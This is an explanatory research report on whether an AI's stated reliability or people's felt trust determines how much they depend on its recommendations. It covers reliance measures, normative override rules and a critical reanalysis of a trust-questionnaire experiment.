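# Does stated reliability or felt trust determine how much people depend on AI recommendations?

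## What does it mean to be told how reliable an AI is, to trust it, and to depend on it?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A radiologist can accept or reject a finding suggested on a scan, and a customs officer can follow or ignore a risk rating for a container. People are often told how good the system is, through a percentage in a manual, a line on the screen or a colleague's remark. They also form an attitude towards the system, which researchers call trust and usually measure with a questionnaire. It is an open question whether this trust does more than the stated quality to determine what people do with the advice. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) raises the question while discussing an experiment that was designed for another purpose. The experiment tested whether filling in a trust questionnaire changes how far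 people then depend on an AI. This report uses the terms "instructed reliability" and "dependence" as that paper does.

An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. A factory inspector checks photographs of machine parts with the help of an AI. When she starts work, her screen displays the message "This system is 80% reliable". She rates her trust in the system as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. She then sees the photographs one at a time, each with the AI's label, "sound" or "defective", and enters her own verdict on each.

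### One percentage, four quantities

The 80% on the screen is the *instructed reliability*, or *stated reliability*, which is what users read or hear, as a number or in words, about how often the system is right. *Actual reliability* is how often the system is right on the cases users give it. The two can differ even when the stated figure is honest. If the manufacturer measured 80% on well-lit studio photographs but the factory has a worse camera, only 70 of every 100 labels may be correct there.

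*Observed reliability* is how often the inspector has seen the system be right. If she learns the truth about each part afterwards, and nine of the first ten labels were correct, the observed reliability is 90%. Short runs are a poor guide to the long-run rate. A system that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get exactly eight right in about 30% of runs of ten, and six or fewer in about one run in eight. Two inspectors using the same software can therefore observe quite different reliability. An inspector who never learns the truth can judge the system only by the parts where she is sure of her own answer.

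Her *believed reliability* is her own estimate, based on all this, of how often the system is right. Whatever figure the screen shows, she may estimate 85%, or 60% if earlier software in the same factory was bad.

Writers also use "confidence" to mean several things. *Felt trust* is the inspector's confidence in the system, the 5 on her questionnaire. *Self-confidence* is her confidence in her own judgment. She may trust the AI a good deal and still overrule it because she trusts herself more. An *AI confidence score* is a number the system displays for one recommendation, such as "defective, 62%". It changes from part to part, while the stated reliability stays at 80% all day. Both can be accurate. For example, a system that is right on 95% of the easy parts and 65% of the hard ones is right on 80% overall if there are equally many of each.

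### Trust as an attitude, dependence as behaviour

*Dependence*, which many authors call reliance, is the degree to which the AI's recommendation determines the user's decision. It shows in the verdicts the inspector enters, regardless of her questionnaire answers. It is hard to infer from those verdicts, though, since she may agree with a label simply because she saw the same crack.

Much of this research follows Lee and See (2004) in separating trust from reliance. Their review, *Trust in Automation*, applied research on trust between people to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See objected to the last two definitions because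 a researcher who defines trust as an intention or a behaviour cannot distinguish its effect from the effects of workload or self-confidence, which also change what people do.

They separated the stages using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which information and experience shape beliefs, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the factory, the inspector would read the 80%, watch a few labels come up, and come to believe that the system is right about four times in five on parts like these. She would grow comfortable with it, which is trust. She would then intend to take its label whenever she cannot decide for herself, and would do so on the next doubtful part.

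Trust combines with self-confidence, perceived risk, workload and the effort of using the system to form the intention to rely on it. A shortage of time or a wrong setting can still keep people from acting on that intention. For example, the inspector may mean to consult the label but find that the conveyor has moved on. This is why Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance".

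Reliance also affects trust, because relying on a machine gives people the chance to see how it performs. Operators can observe an automatic pump controller only while it is running the pump, so if they distrust it and switch it off, they have little opportunity to regain trust in it. The inspector can reassess her trust more easily, because the label appears whether or not she follows it.

Lee and See hold that trust can draw on information about what a machine achieves (performance), how it works (process) or what its designers made it for (purpose). "80% reliable" describes only performance. Before there is any track record, a clear description of the machine's purpose may matter more. They also regard trust as ultimately an affective response. Calculation, reputation and judgements by category all contribute to it, but they argue that feeling influences analysis more strongly than the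 reverse. Their model therefore does not require felt trust to rise and fall in step with a stated percentage.

Lee and See expected trust to influence reliance mainly where automation is complex and imperfect, and where people must adapt to unforeseen circumstances and cannot work through all the options. Sorting photographs with an aid whose accuracy has been announced is very different from those conditions. If trust had little effect on reliance in such a task, that would be compatible with Lee and See's view, and it would be weak evidence about how trust affects reliance in a cockpit.

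Trust is also harder to separate from belief in practice than in the diagram. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust questionnaires often ask both whether a person trusts a system and whether the system is reliable. The second question comes close to measuring believed reliability. They doubt that researchers can, or even should, fully separate trust from believed reliability, though they hold that the two are not identical. A single score may also hide a mix of trust and distrust. Scharowski and Perrig (2024) examined two trust questionnaires with 1,485 participants and argue that trust and distrust are distinct attitudes that can coexist, and that researchers should measure both.

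The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a related dispute among philosophers. On "doxastic" accounts, trusting someone to do something involves a belief, which in the simplest version is the belief that they will do it. On "non-doxastic" accounts, trust doesn't require a belief and consists in some other attitude, such as optimism. Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is relying on someone to do something and believing they will do it. Affective trust adds the expectation that they *ought* to do it, and only this kind can be betrayed. An inspector's trust in an image classifier looks mostly predictive. If it is entirely predictive, a good measure of her trust would largely measure what she believes about the classifier's accuracy, and there would be much less reason to ask whether belief or trust determines how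 much she depends on it.

### Misuse and disuse

People can depend on automation too much or too little. The standard names for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who call overreliance *misuse* and neglect or underuse *disuse*. They also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

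According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 parts in the factory are defective, and that the system is right about 80% of the defective parts and 80% of the sound ones. It flags 8 of the 10 defective parts and 198 of the 990 sound ones. An inspector who has read "80% reliable" on the screen will find that 198 of the 206 alarms are false, and she may well stop looking at them, even though the statement was correct.

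Misuse and disuse describe behaviour. Lee and See call the corresponding attitudes *overtrust*, when trust exceeds what the system can do, and *distrust*, when it falls short. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches the system's capability, and they expect overtrust to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. Misuse and disuse may also arise because operators misjudge how useful the automated or the manual option is, according to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002). A person can make that error without feeling particularly warm or cold towards the machine.

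### Three causal pictures

Suppose the factory now changes the reliability stated on the screen from 80% to 95% but leaves the AI as it was. The next day, the inspector follows more of the AI's labels. The new number could have caused this change in at least three ways.

The higher figure may have led her to think better of the system, trust it more and therefore follow it more. This is Lee and See's chain without the side branches. On this *trust picture*, changing the stated reliability should not change dependence if felt trust stays the same.

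On the *direct picture*, the statement changes her behaviour without first changing how much she trusts the AI. She might treat the figure as her employer's instruction about how often to agree, or as a target, even while privately doubting it. Her dependence should then change even though her felt trust has not.

In the *belief picture*, believed reliability causes both trust and dependence. The new figure raises her estimate of the system's accuracy, which makes following the labels look like the better choice and separately nudges up her answer on the trust questionnaire. Trust and dependence would then tend to rise together without either causing the other, so a correlation between them would not establish the trust picture. If the statement changes and felt trust does not, the prediction depends on her estimate. Her dependence should change if the estimate has moved and the questionnaire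 has failed to register it, but not if she has dismissed the new figure.

An unchanged trust score is therefore evidence against the trust picture, but it doesn't help distinguish between the other two. To tell those apart, a researcher has to ask people how accurate they think the system is, or find cases where they don't believe what they read. The table shows what each picture, taken alone, predicts for dependence.

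| Picture | Statement changes, felt trust does not | Statement changes, believed reliability does not | Felt trust changes, statement and believed reliability do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | No change | No change | Change |
| Direct | Change | Change | No change |
| Belief | Change only if believed reliability has changed | No change | No change |

The last column describes an experiment in which researchers would give the system a friendlier voice, keep its accuracy and label the same, and test whether people who like it better also follow its recommendations more.

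Real evidence will be less clear than the table. A seven-point scale is coarse, so a defender of the trust picture can always reply that trust rose by too little for the scale to detect. More than one picture can also be true, of different people or of the same person at different times. An inspector might rely on the number on the screen at first, because she has nothing else to go on, and on a feeling about the system a month later.

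The answer matters to anyone who monitors such a system. McGrath et al. (2025) call measuring trust a fundamental question for bringing AI into organisations, because too much trust risks misuse and too little risks disuse. If the trust picture is right, a regular trust survey is a sensible warning system for the factory. If either of the others is right, whoever writes the line on the screen influences every verdict the inspector enters, and a manufacturer who changed 80% to 95% could cause more wrong labels to go through without any unusual change in the survey results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore want researchers to treat reliance as a behaviour in its own right and to examine it case by case.

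The remedy would differ too. If inspectors act on how accurate they believe the system is, the factory can detect the effect of an inflated figure by asking them for their own estimates, and can correct those estimates by showing them the system's record. If they follow the figure without believing it, neither step would help much, and the factory would have to change the figure.

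## How is dependence measured, and how much dependence would be right?

Before the factory can say whether a new figure on the screen has changed the inspector's dependence, it has to choose a measure, and the common measures can give very different answers about the same person. One set of numbers makes it possible to compare them. Suppose that the AI labels 100 photographs and is right about 80 of them, and that the inspector, working alone, would be right about 60. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to go wrong on photographs she misjudges than on any others. On average, the photographs then divide up like this:

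| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone right | 48 | 12 |
| Inspector alone wrong | 32 | 8 |

Because there are only two labels, the inspector and the AI give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong. With the screen switched off, she would therefore match the AI on 48 + 8 = 56 photographs and disagree with it on the other 44.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*:

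agreement rate = final answers that equal the AI's ÷ all cases

Say the inspector's final verdict equals the AI's label on 80 of the 100 photographs. It is tempting to conclude that she leaned on the AI four times out of five. But 56 of those matches would have happened anyway. If she kept her answer on those 56, the other 24 must come from the 44 disagreements, so she took the AI's answer in only about 55% of the cases where it differed from her own. This is her *switch rate*:

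switch rate = initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

The agreement rate reflects skill as well as dependence. An inspector who is always right will agree with this AI on the 80 photographs it labels correctly without depending on it at all, so her switch rate is zero. In the experiment by Schrills and colleagues, participants' agreement matched the reliability they had been told, but an 80% agreement rate alone does not show how much they used the advice.

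The two measures also differ in real data. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes experiments in which people received advice from several AIs at once. In one task where the AIs were unanimous, the agreement rate was 91% and the switch rate was 56%. If no participant abandoned an answer that matched the AIs' advice, roughly 80% of initial answers must already have matched it.

The switch rate doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones, and it leaves out any influence the AI has when it confirms the user's first answer, such as stopping her from rechecking it. When a skilled person works with an accurate system, the two seldom disagree, so the rate is based on few cases.

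### When the advice is a number

For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the user covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the inspector first estimates that 20% of the parts in a crate are defective, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 35%, she has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. When there are only two labels, she can only keep her answer or switch to the AI's, so her average weight across the cases where they first disagree is the rate at which she switches.

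In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students in Osaka to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then showed them advice and let them revise their estimates. The students gave an average weight of 0.592 to advice from ChatGPT and 0.326 to advice from fellow students. Fu and Hanaki dropped 116 of 2,610 observations because the first estimate equalled the advice, which makes the denominator zero. Small denominators can also produce extreme weights. Someone who starts at 50, receives the advice 51 and ends at 54 gets a weight of 4.

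Researchers treat such values differently. Fu and Hanaki kept negative weights, which arise when people move away from the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes all cases with a gap under five units and truncates every weight to between 0 and 1. It reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Because of these differences in method, the higher figure of 0.592 from Osaka doesn't show that the students there depended more on their AI.

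Different individual behaviour can also produce the same average weight. The average is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or if half of them adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. Fu and Hanaki therefore analysed whether people moved separately from how far they moved. A larger gap between the first estimate and the advice made people more likely to move, but those who did gave the advice less weight.

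### Good switches and bad switches

Two further measures take the correctness of the advice into account. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases in which the user starts out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers those in which the user starts out right and the AI is wrong:

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

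RSR = right first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

In the example, RAIR concerns 32 photographs and RSR concerns 12. Suppose the inspector made 20 of her 24 switches on the 32 photographs and the other 4 on the 12. Her RAIR is 20 ÷ 32, or 63%, and her RSR is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. If she had switched on 55% of disagreements regardless of who was right, her RAIR would have been 55% and her RSR 45%. The two should add up to about 100% for anyone who switches blindly, so her total of 130% is a sign that she can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

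Using RAIR or RSR alone can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A researcher who measured only RAIR would have recorded an improvement and missed the drop in RSR. The intervals were wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain in RAIR and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the drop in RSR.

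Both measures exclude the 56 photographs on which the inspector and the AI agree from the start. RSR is also unreliable when the AI is good, because in a session of 20 photographs it would be calculated from only two or three.

### Alarms and time

Some systems speak up only when they detect a problem, and then silence is advice too. Researchers who study alarms call acting on an alarm *compliance*, and taking no action while the alarm is silent *reliance*, a narrower use of that word than elsewhere in this literature:

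compliance rate = alarms the user acts on ÷ all alarms

reliance rate = silent cases in which the user takes no action ÷ all silent cases

Suppose half of the 100 parts are defective, the AI is equally accurate on sound and defective parts, and it now flags only the parts it classifies as defective. It will then flag 50. One inspector removes all 50, plus 20 that the AI did not flag, so her compliance is 100% and her reliance is 60%. Another removes 30 of the flagged parts and nothing else, which gives 60% compliance and 100% reliance. Both agree with the AI on 80 parts, but they will make different mistakes. The false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley blamed for disuse should mainly reduce compliance. Like the agreement rate, both measures reflect skill as well as dependence.

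*Completion time* is an indirect measure:

completion time = moment of the final answer − moment the case appears

If the inspector needs 12 seconds per photograph when working alone and 5 seconds with the AI's label in view, she may be checking less, or the label may be helping her find the crack sooner. People who check the advice carefully will be slow whether they accept or reject it, so time is best used alongside a measure of what they decided.

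### Asking for an answer first

Calculating the switch rate, the weight of advice, RAIR or RSR requires knowing what the user answered before seeing the advice, while agreement, compliance, reliance on silence and completion time can be measured without it. Researchers usually ask users for this initial answer, as in older research on human advice, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this judge-advisor framework as a forerunner of research on reliance on AI.

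Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice has drawbacks. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that many real decisions include no such independent judgment, and that people may anchor on an answer once they have given it. Asking first also makes completion time nearly useless as a measure of dependence, since the inspector has to finish examining the photograph before she sees the label. With chatbots, there may be no first answer to ask for. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, argues that people may consult the system as their main source of information, or to explore a topic, before they have decided anything.

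A comparison group can avoid this problem. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses people who worked without the AI to estimate how often those with the AI would have disagreed with it. In the factory, inspectors would match the AI's labels 56% of the time without it and 80% of the time with it. Agreement would therefore rise by 24 of a possible 44 percentage points, which again gives 55%. The paper calculates this rate for each case separately and averages the results. When everyone in the comparison group already agreed with the AI, the paper sets the acceptance rate to zero. This lowers the average because it treats cases in which nobody had anything to accept as if people had refused the advice.

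### Always following, and matching

None of these measures says how much dependence would be right. Start with someone who has no idea which of the AI's labels are wrong and has no useful opinion of her own. Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected accuracy of such a person. If she agrees with the AI in a share *A* of cases and the AI is right in a share *p*, then:

final accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

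With *p* at 80%, each extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy, so she should agree every time and score 80%. If she instead takes "80% reliable" as a guide to how often to agree, she follows 80 of every 100 labels and enters the opposite of the other 20, picked at random. Her expected accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Choosing an option as often as it is right, rather than always choosing the one most likely to be right, is called *probability matching*. Here it produces, on average, 12 fewer correct verdicts in every 100 than always agreeing.

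The inspector with some skill of her own does slightly better at the same agreement rate, because she overrides the AI only where her own judgment differs. If she switches to the AI's answer on 24 of her 44 disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 71 right, which is still worse than always following the AI.

If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a person who agrees with it 80 times can score anywhere from 60% to 100%. All 20 overrides may correct the AI's mistakes, as they do for the inspector who is always right, or all 20 may replace correct labels with wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest treating agreement above the AI's accuracy as over-reliance and agreement below it as under-reliance, since a perfect score is possible only when the two are equal. This is an odd standard for real users, because it classes a person who always follows the AI and scores 80% as over-reliant,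 but classes a probability matcher, who follows it at random 80% of the time and scores 68%, as relying on it the right amount.

### When to override

To beat 80%, the inspector has to override the AI on the right photographs, and her self-confidence may help her find them. Suppose that it is *calibrated*, meaning that she is right on 90% of the photographs where she is 90% sure before seeing the label, and so on for other levels. Let *c* be her confidence in her answer on one photograph and *p* the AI's accuracy. If she and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. The chance that she is right and the AI wrong is c × (1 − p). The chance that she is wrong and the AI right is (1 − c) × p. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in her favour:

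odds that the inspector is right = [c ÷ (1 − c)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

These odds favour her only when *c* is greater than *p*, so with this AI she should override only when she is more than 80% sure. If she is 90% sure, her own odds are 9 to 1 and the AI's are 4 to 1, so the odds in her favour are 2.25 to 1 and she will be right in about 69% of such disagreements. If she is 70% sure, she will be right in only 37% of them, although without the AI it would have been sensible to back her own answer.

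The rule assumes that the AI is right 80% of the time however sure she is, and that it is equally accurate on sound and defective parts. If the AI does better on the photographs that are easy for her, she needs more than 80% confidence to overrule it on those. The rule also assumes that she believes the 80% figure and that it is true of these photographs. If the AI displays a trustworthy confidence score for each label, she should use that score instead of the general figure.

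Finally, the two kinds of mistake must cost the same. If letting a defective part through costs four times as much as scrapping a sound one, she should overrule the label "sound" once she is more than 50% sure the part is defective, but overrule the label "defective" only when she is more than 94% sure the part is sound.

How often an inspector should override the AI depends on how her confidence varies from part to part. If she is 60% sure about every part, she should never override it. Another inspector who is also right 60% of the time may recognise 20 parts in 100 with certainty and guess at the other 80. The AI will contradict her on about 4 of those 20. If she overrides it on those 4 and follows it on the rest, she will get 84 right and agree with the AI on 96.

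Under these assumptions, including that all mistakes are equally serious, a person who is right 60% of the time alone should agree with this AI on at least about 89 of every 100 photographs. She should override it most often if she is just over 80% sure about a third of the photographs and guesses at the rest. The AI will then contradict her on about 32% of that third, or 11 photographs. An agreement rate of 80% would mean that she was using the AI too little.

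### Outcome or strategy

Most researchers consider reliance appropriate if the user accepts the AI's advice when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this *outcome-graded* reliance and object to it for two reasons. First, nobody can know whether a decision was appropriate until the result is in. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. Second, identical decisions can be classified differently under this definition. For example, two loan applications may contain the same information and receive the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults.

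They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the user follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would and rejects its advice otherwise. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, follows the AI and hits one of its rare errors, her reliance counts as inappropriate under the outcome definition. That classification seems plainly wrong. In the factory, an inspector who is never more than 80% sure and always follows the AI would make 20 inappropriate decisions in 100 under the outcome definition and none under the strategy definition.

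Grading by outcome has a large practical advantage because researchers can do it from the answers alone. Grading by strategy requires knowing what the user could have expected, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that this depends on which information is considered, such as the AI's past performance, the details of the case, the recommendation itself or an explanation. A stated reliability can make the problem harder. If the screen shows 80% but the AI is right on only 70% of the photographs in this factory, an inspector who is 75% sure should follow the AI according to what she has read but override it according to the facts. A researcher has to decide whether to attribute a wrong choice to her or to the displayed figure.

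An outcome score can also rise without any improvement in the user's judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one way of presenting the advice and by 3.8 with another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. When an AI is right more often than not, people who follow it more will score better on average even if they can't tell its good advice from bad.

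### Two ways to lose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting outcomes can even mislead about whether someone should rely on an AI more or less. Suppose the inspector follows the AI in 34 of her 44 disagreements with it, chosen at random. She will accept about 17 wrong labels and reject about 7 right ones. Most of her errors look like over-reliance, yet she would do better by relying on the AI more, because she scores about 75% and would score 80% if she always followed it.

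Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer given that it differs from her own, which is the switch rate. They then ask how much performance she loses through relying too much or too little, and how much through relying on the wrong cases. This requires four scores:

- *R₀*, the baseline, is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
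- *R*, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the information in each case to choose between the two answers.
- *Rᵐ* is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real user does.
- *B* is the real user's score.

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

The inspector who is certain about 20 parts and guesses at the rest has a baseline of 80 and a benchmark of 84. Suppose she ignores her own certainty, follows the AI in 24 of the 44 disagreements, and gets 71 parts right. Someone who switched equally often but kept their own answer in the 4 disagreements where they were certain would get about 74. She loses nearly 10 correct verdicts by following the AI too seldom and between 3 and 4 by following it in the wrong cases. Dividing by the 4 points that ideal teamwork could add gives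 a reliance loss of about 2.4 and a discrimination loss of about 0.9. Telling her more forcefully that the AI is good should help with the reliance loss, which is most of the total.

Suppose that she follows the AI in 40 of the 44 disagreements, which is the ideal rate, but follows it on the 4 photographs where she is certain and overrides it on 4 where she is guessing. She gets about 78 right, and the whole loss comes from poor discrimination. A better general impression of the AI's accuracy would not help her unless it also led her to pay attention to her own certainty.

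Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

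In another study, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the AI's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to those who saw a heatmap explanation, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI's judgment was better than their own. Although the figure was the same for every review, people could compare it with their own confidence in each judgment.

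In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted re-arrest. When they had to give their own prediction before seeing the AI's, their reliance loss was lower and their discrimination loss slightly higher. This suggests that asking for people's own predictions first, which is how most researchers measure dependence, also changes it.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed outcomes as if someone could have predicted them from the details of each case, which sets the highest possible benchmark. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions. The framework requires the person's own answer to each case and covers only a choice between her answer and the AI's, so it doesn't yet apply to numerical estimates.

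### No agreed yardstick

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no settled way of measuring it. Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance, ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight reported the agreement rate, eight reported the switch rate, and only one used the weight of advice. In twenty experiments, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, and in twenty, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measurement across the whole field is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

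The same behaviour can also receive different names. Ten of the experiments use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares only the final answer with the advice. Another ten use the view behind RAIR and RSR, which considers only initial disagreements. Suppose an inspector never looks at the AI's labels, and she and the AI are both wrong on 8 photographs. Under the traditional view, these count as over-reliance, although she has not relied on the AI at all. Under the other view, they are left out. The review's appendix defines over-reliance a third way, as the number of right answers changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. By that formula she scores zero, and an inspector who follows every label scores 12 ÷ 44, or 27%.

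Some researchers also use the word "trust" for behaviour, despite Lee and See's objection. Lai and Tan, for example, measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations, so their figures cannot show whether felt trust leads people to accept advice.

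## What did the experiment behind the claim do and find?

Schrills and colleagues measured felt trust and dependence separately, using a questionnaire for trust and people's answers and the time they took for dependence, to see whether trust would affect dependence. Schrills's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, reproduces the manuscript that the group submitted to the journal. The manuscript is much more detailed than the published abstract, and its figures do not support everything in that abstract.

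### Can a question change behaviour?

Psychologists use the term *question-behaviour effect* for the finding that answering questions about a behaviour changes that behaviour. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised their self-reported exercise two months later by 12%. In another study, questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption a year later by 18%.

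Such effects are usually small. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.24, so people who answered the questions differed from those who did not by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for behaviours that are easy or socially desirable. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, compared this review with another that had reached a different conclusion, and judged the case for using the effect in public health to be limited. But Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, warn that the effect can bias trials.

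To find out whether trust predicts dependence, researchers have to ask about trust first, because people who rate their trust afterwards may just be describing what they did. But if the question makes people reflect, they may treat the AI's advice differently from people at work, who don't normally fill in a questionnaire before a decision. Schrills and colleagues expected this reflection to make people depend on the AI less than those who hadn't answered trust questions. They also predicted that a long questionnaire would lower dependence more than a single question, and that asking early would lower it more than asking late.

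### The task

The participants solved puzzles made of *Kandinsky Figures*, which are square images containing coloured geometric shapes. Each puzzle showed five figures side by side. Four followed a hidden rule, such as "red objects are above blue objects", and the participant had to pick the one that broke it. When the AI helped, its recommendation appeared in a line of text beside the figures.

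This is a convenient task for studying dependence. Nobody brings expert knowledge to it, every puzzle has one correct answer, and people can check the AI's advice themselves if they are willing to spend the time. The researchers recruited 149 residents of the United Kingdom through the online platform Prolific and took them through four stages:

| Stage | Puzzles | AI advice | AI actually right |
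|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation | 20, with the rule on display | Participants judged whether it was correct | 80% |
| Baseline | 10 | None | – |
| Block 1 | 30 | Shown with the figures | 100% |
| Block 2 | 20 | Shown with the figures | 100% |

At the start, the researchers told all participants that the AI was right 80% of the time. They scripted the AI to match this figure in the familiarisation stage. In the two test blocks, the AI made no mistakes, but the participants did not know this.

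The rule changed after every ten puzzles in the test blocks, and participants then saw the old rule. They could use it to work out whether the AI had been right, but only from memory, because they couldn't go back to earlier puzzles. Everyone received £3.50, and anyone who scored above 90% received another £2.

The four experimental groups differed in when they answered questions about trust and how many they answered. Before block 1, 24 people answered the single question "How much do you trust the system?" and 35 completed a longer questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Before block 2, 32 other people answered the single question and 35 completed the longer questionnaire. A control group of 23 answered neither. All answers were on a six-point scale. The longer questionnaire is the most widely used in the field, but Scharowski and Brühlmann found in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024) that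 its items mix trust with distrust.

### What "78%" means

The manuscript reports agreement with the AI as *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Picking one of five figures at random will match the AI's choice about 20% of the time if the answers are spread evenly over the five positions. A person who agrees with the AI on 80% of the puzzles therefore has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. The researchers report kappa as a percentage, so it is easy to mistake for an agreement rate.

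Average kappa over both blocks was 78%. Schrills and the other researchers compare this with the stated reliability of 80% and say participants followed the AI in around 80% of decisions. But a kappa of 78% converts to an agreement rate of roughly 83%, with about 81% in block 1 and 85% in block 2. These rates are still fairly close to 80%, but less close than they appear in the manuscript, and the gap grew from block 1 to block 2.

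### No sign that the questionnaire mattered

In block 1, average kappa was 75.5% in the control group and 75.8% in both the single-question groups and the long-questionnaire groups. In block 2, the figures were 79.5%, 81.6% and 81.5%, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the number of questions had no detectable effect on dependence either.

In the block 1 comparison, the single-question and long-questionnaire groups included the 67 people who would only answer their trust questions later, so more than half of the "questioned" participants had not yet been questioned. A cleaner comparison, using the group averages, gives an average kappa of 74.7% for the 59 people who had already answered and 76.5% for the 90 who had not. The difference is about 0.09 standard deviations in the predicted direction, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.42.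 The experiment therefore gives no evidence for a question-behaviour effect, but it can't rule out one as large as the 0.24 that Wood and colleagues found on average. Block 2 doesn't help much, because with only 23 people in the control group and 126 in the other groups, a comparison would detect an effect of that size less than one time in five.

People questioned before block 1 had a kappa of 74.7% in that block, and people questioned before block 2 had a kappa of 81.9% in block 2. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers attribute it mainly to a general rise between the blocks, from an average of 75.8% to 81.2% over all participants. They found no significant differences in completion time.

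They also tried to test for the *mere-measurement effect*, in which asking people about an attitude makes them act more consistently with it. A trust questionnaire might make trusting people follow the AI more and distrustful people follow it less, leaving the average unchanged. The control group had no trust scores, so the researchers generated random ones with the same average and spread as the real scores. Because random scores contain no information about how much each person trusted the AI, this analysis provides very little evidence about whether measuring trust strengthened its link to behaviour.

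### How weak was the link with trust?

The published abstract and the manuscript's abstract both describe the correlations between trust and dependence as "notably low". But the manuscript's results section describes them as moderate, reporting 0.45 for the single question and 0.42 for the long questionnaire, both with *p* below 0.001. "Moderate" is the better description by the usual conventions.

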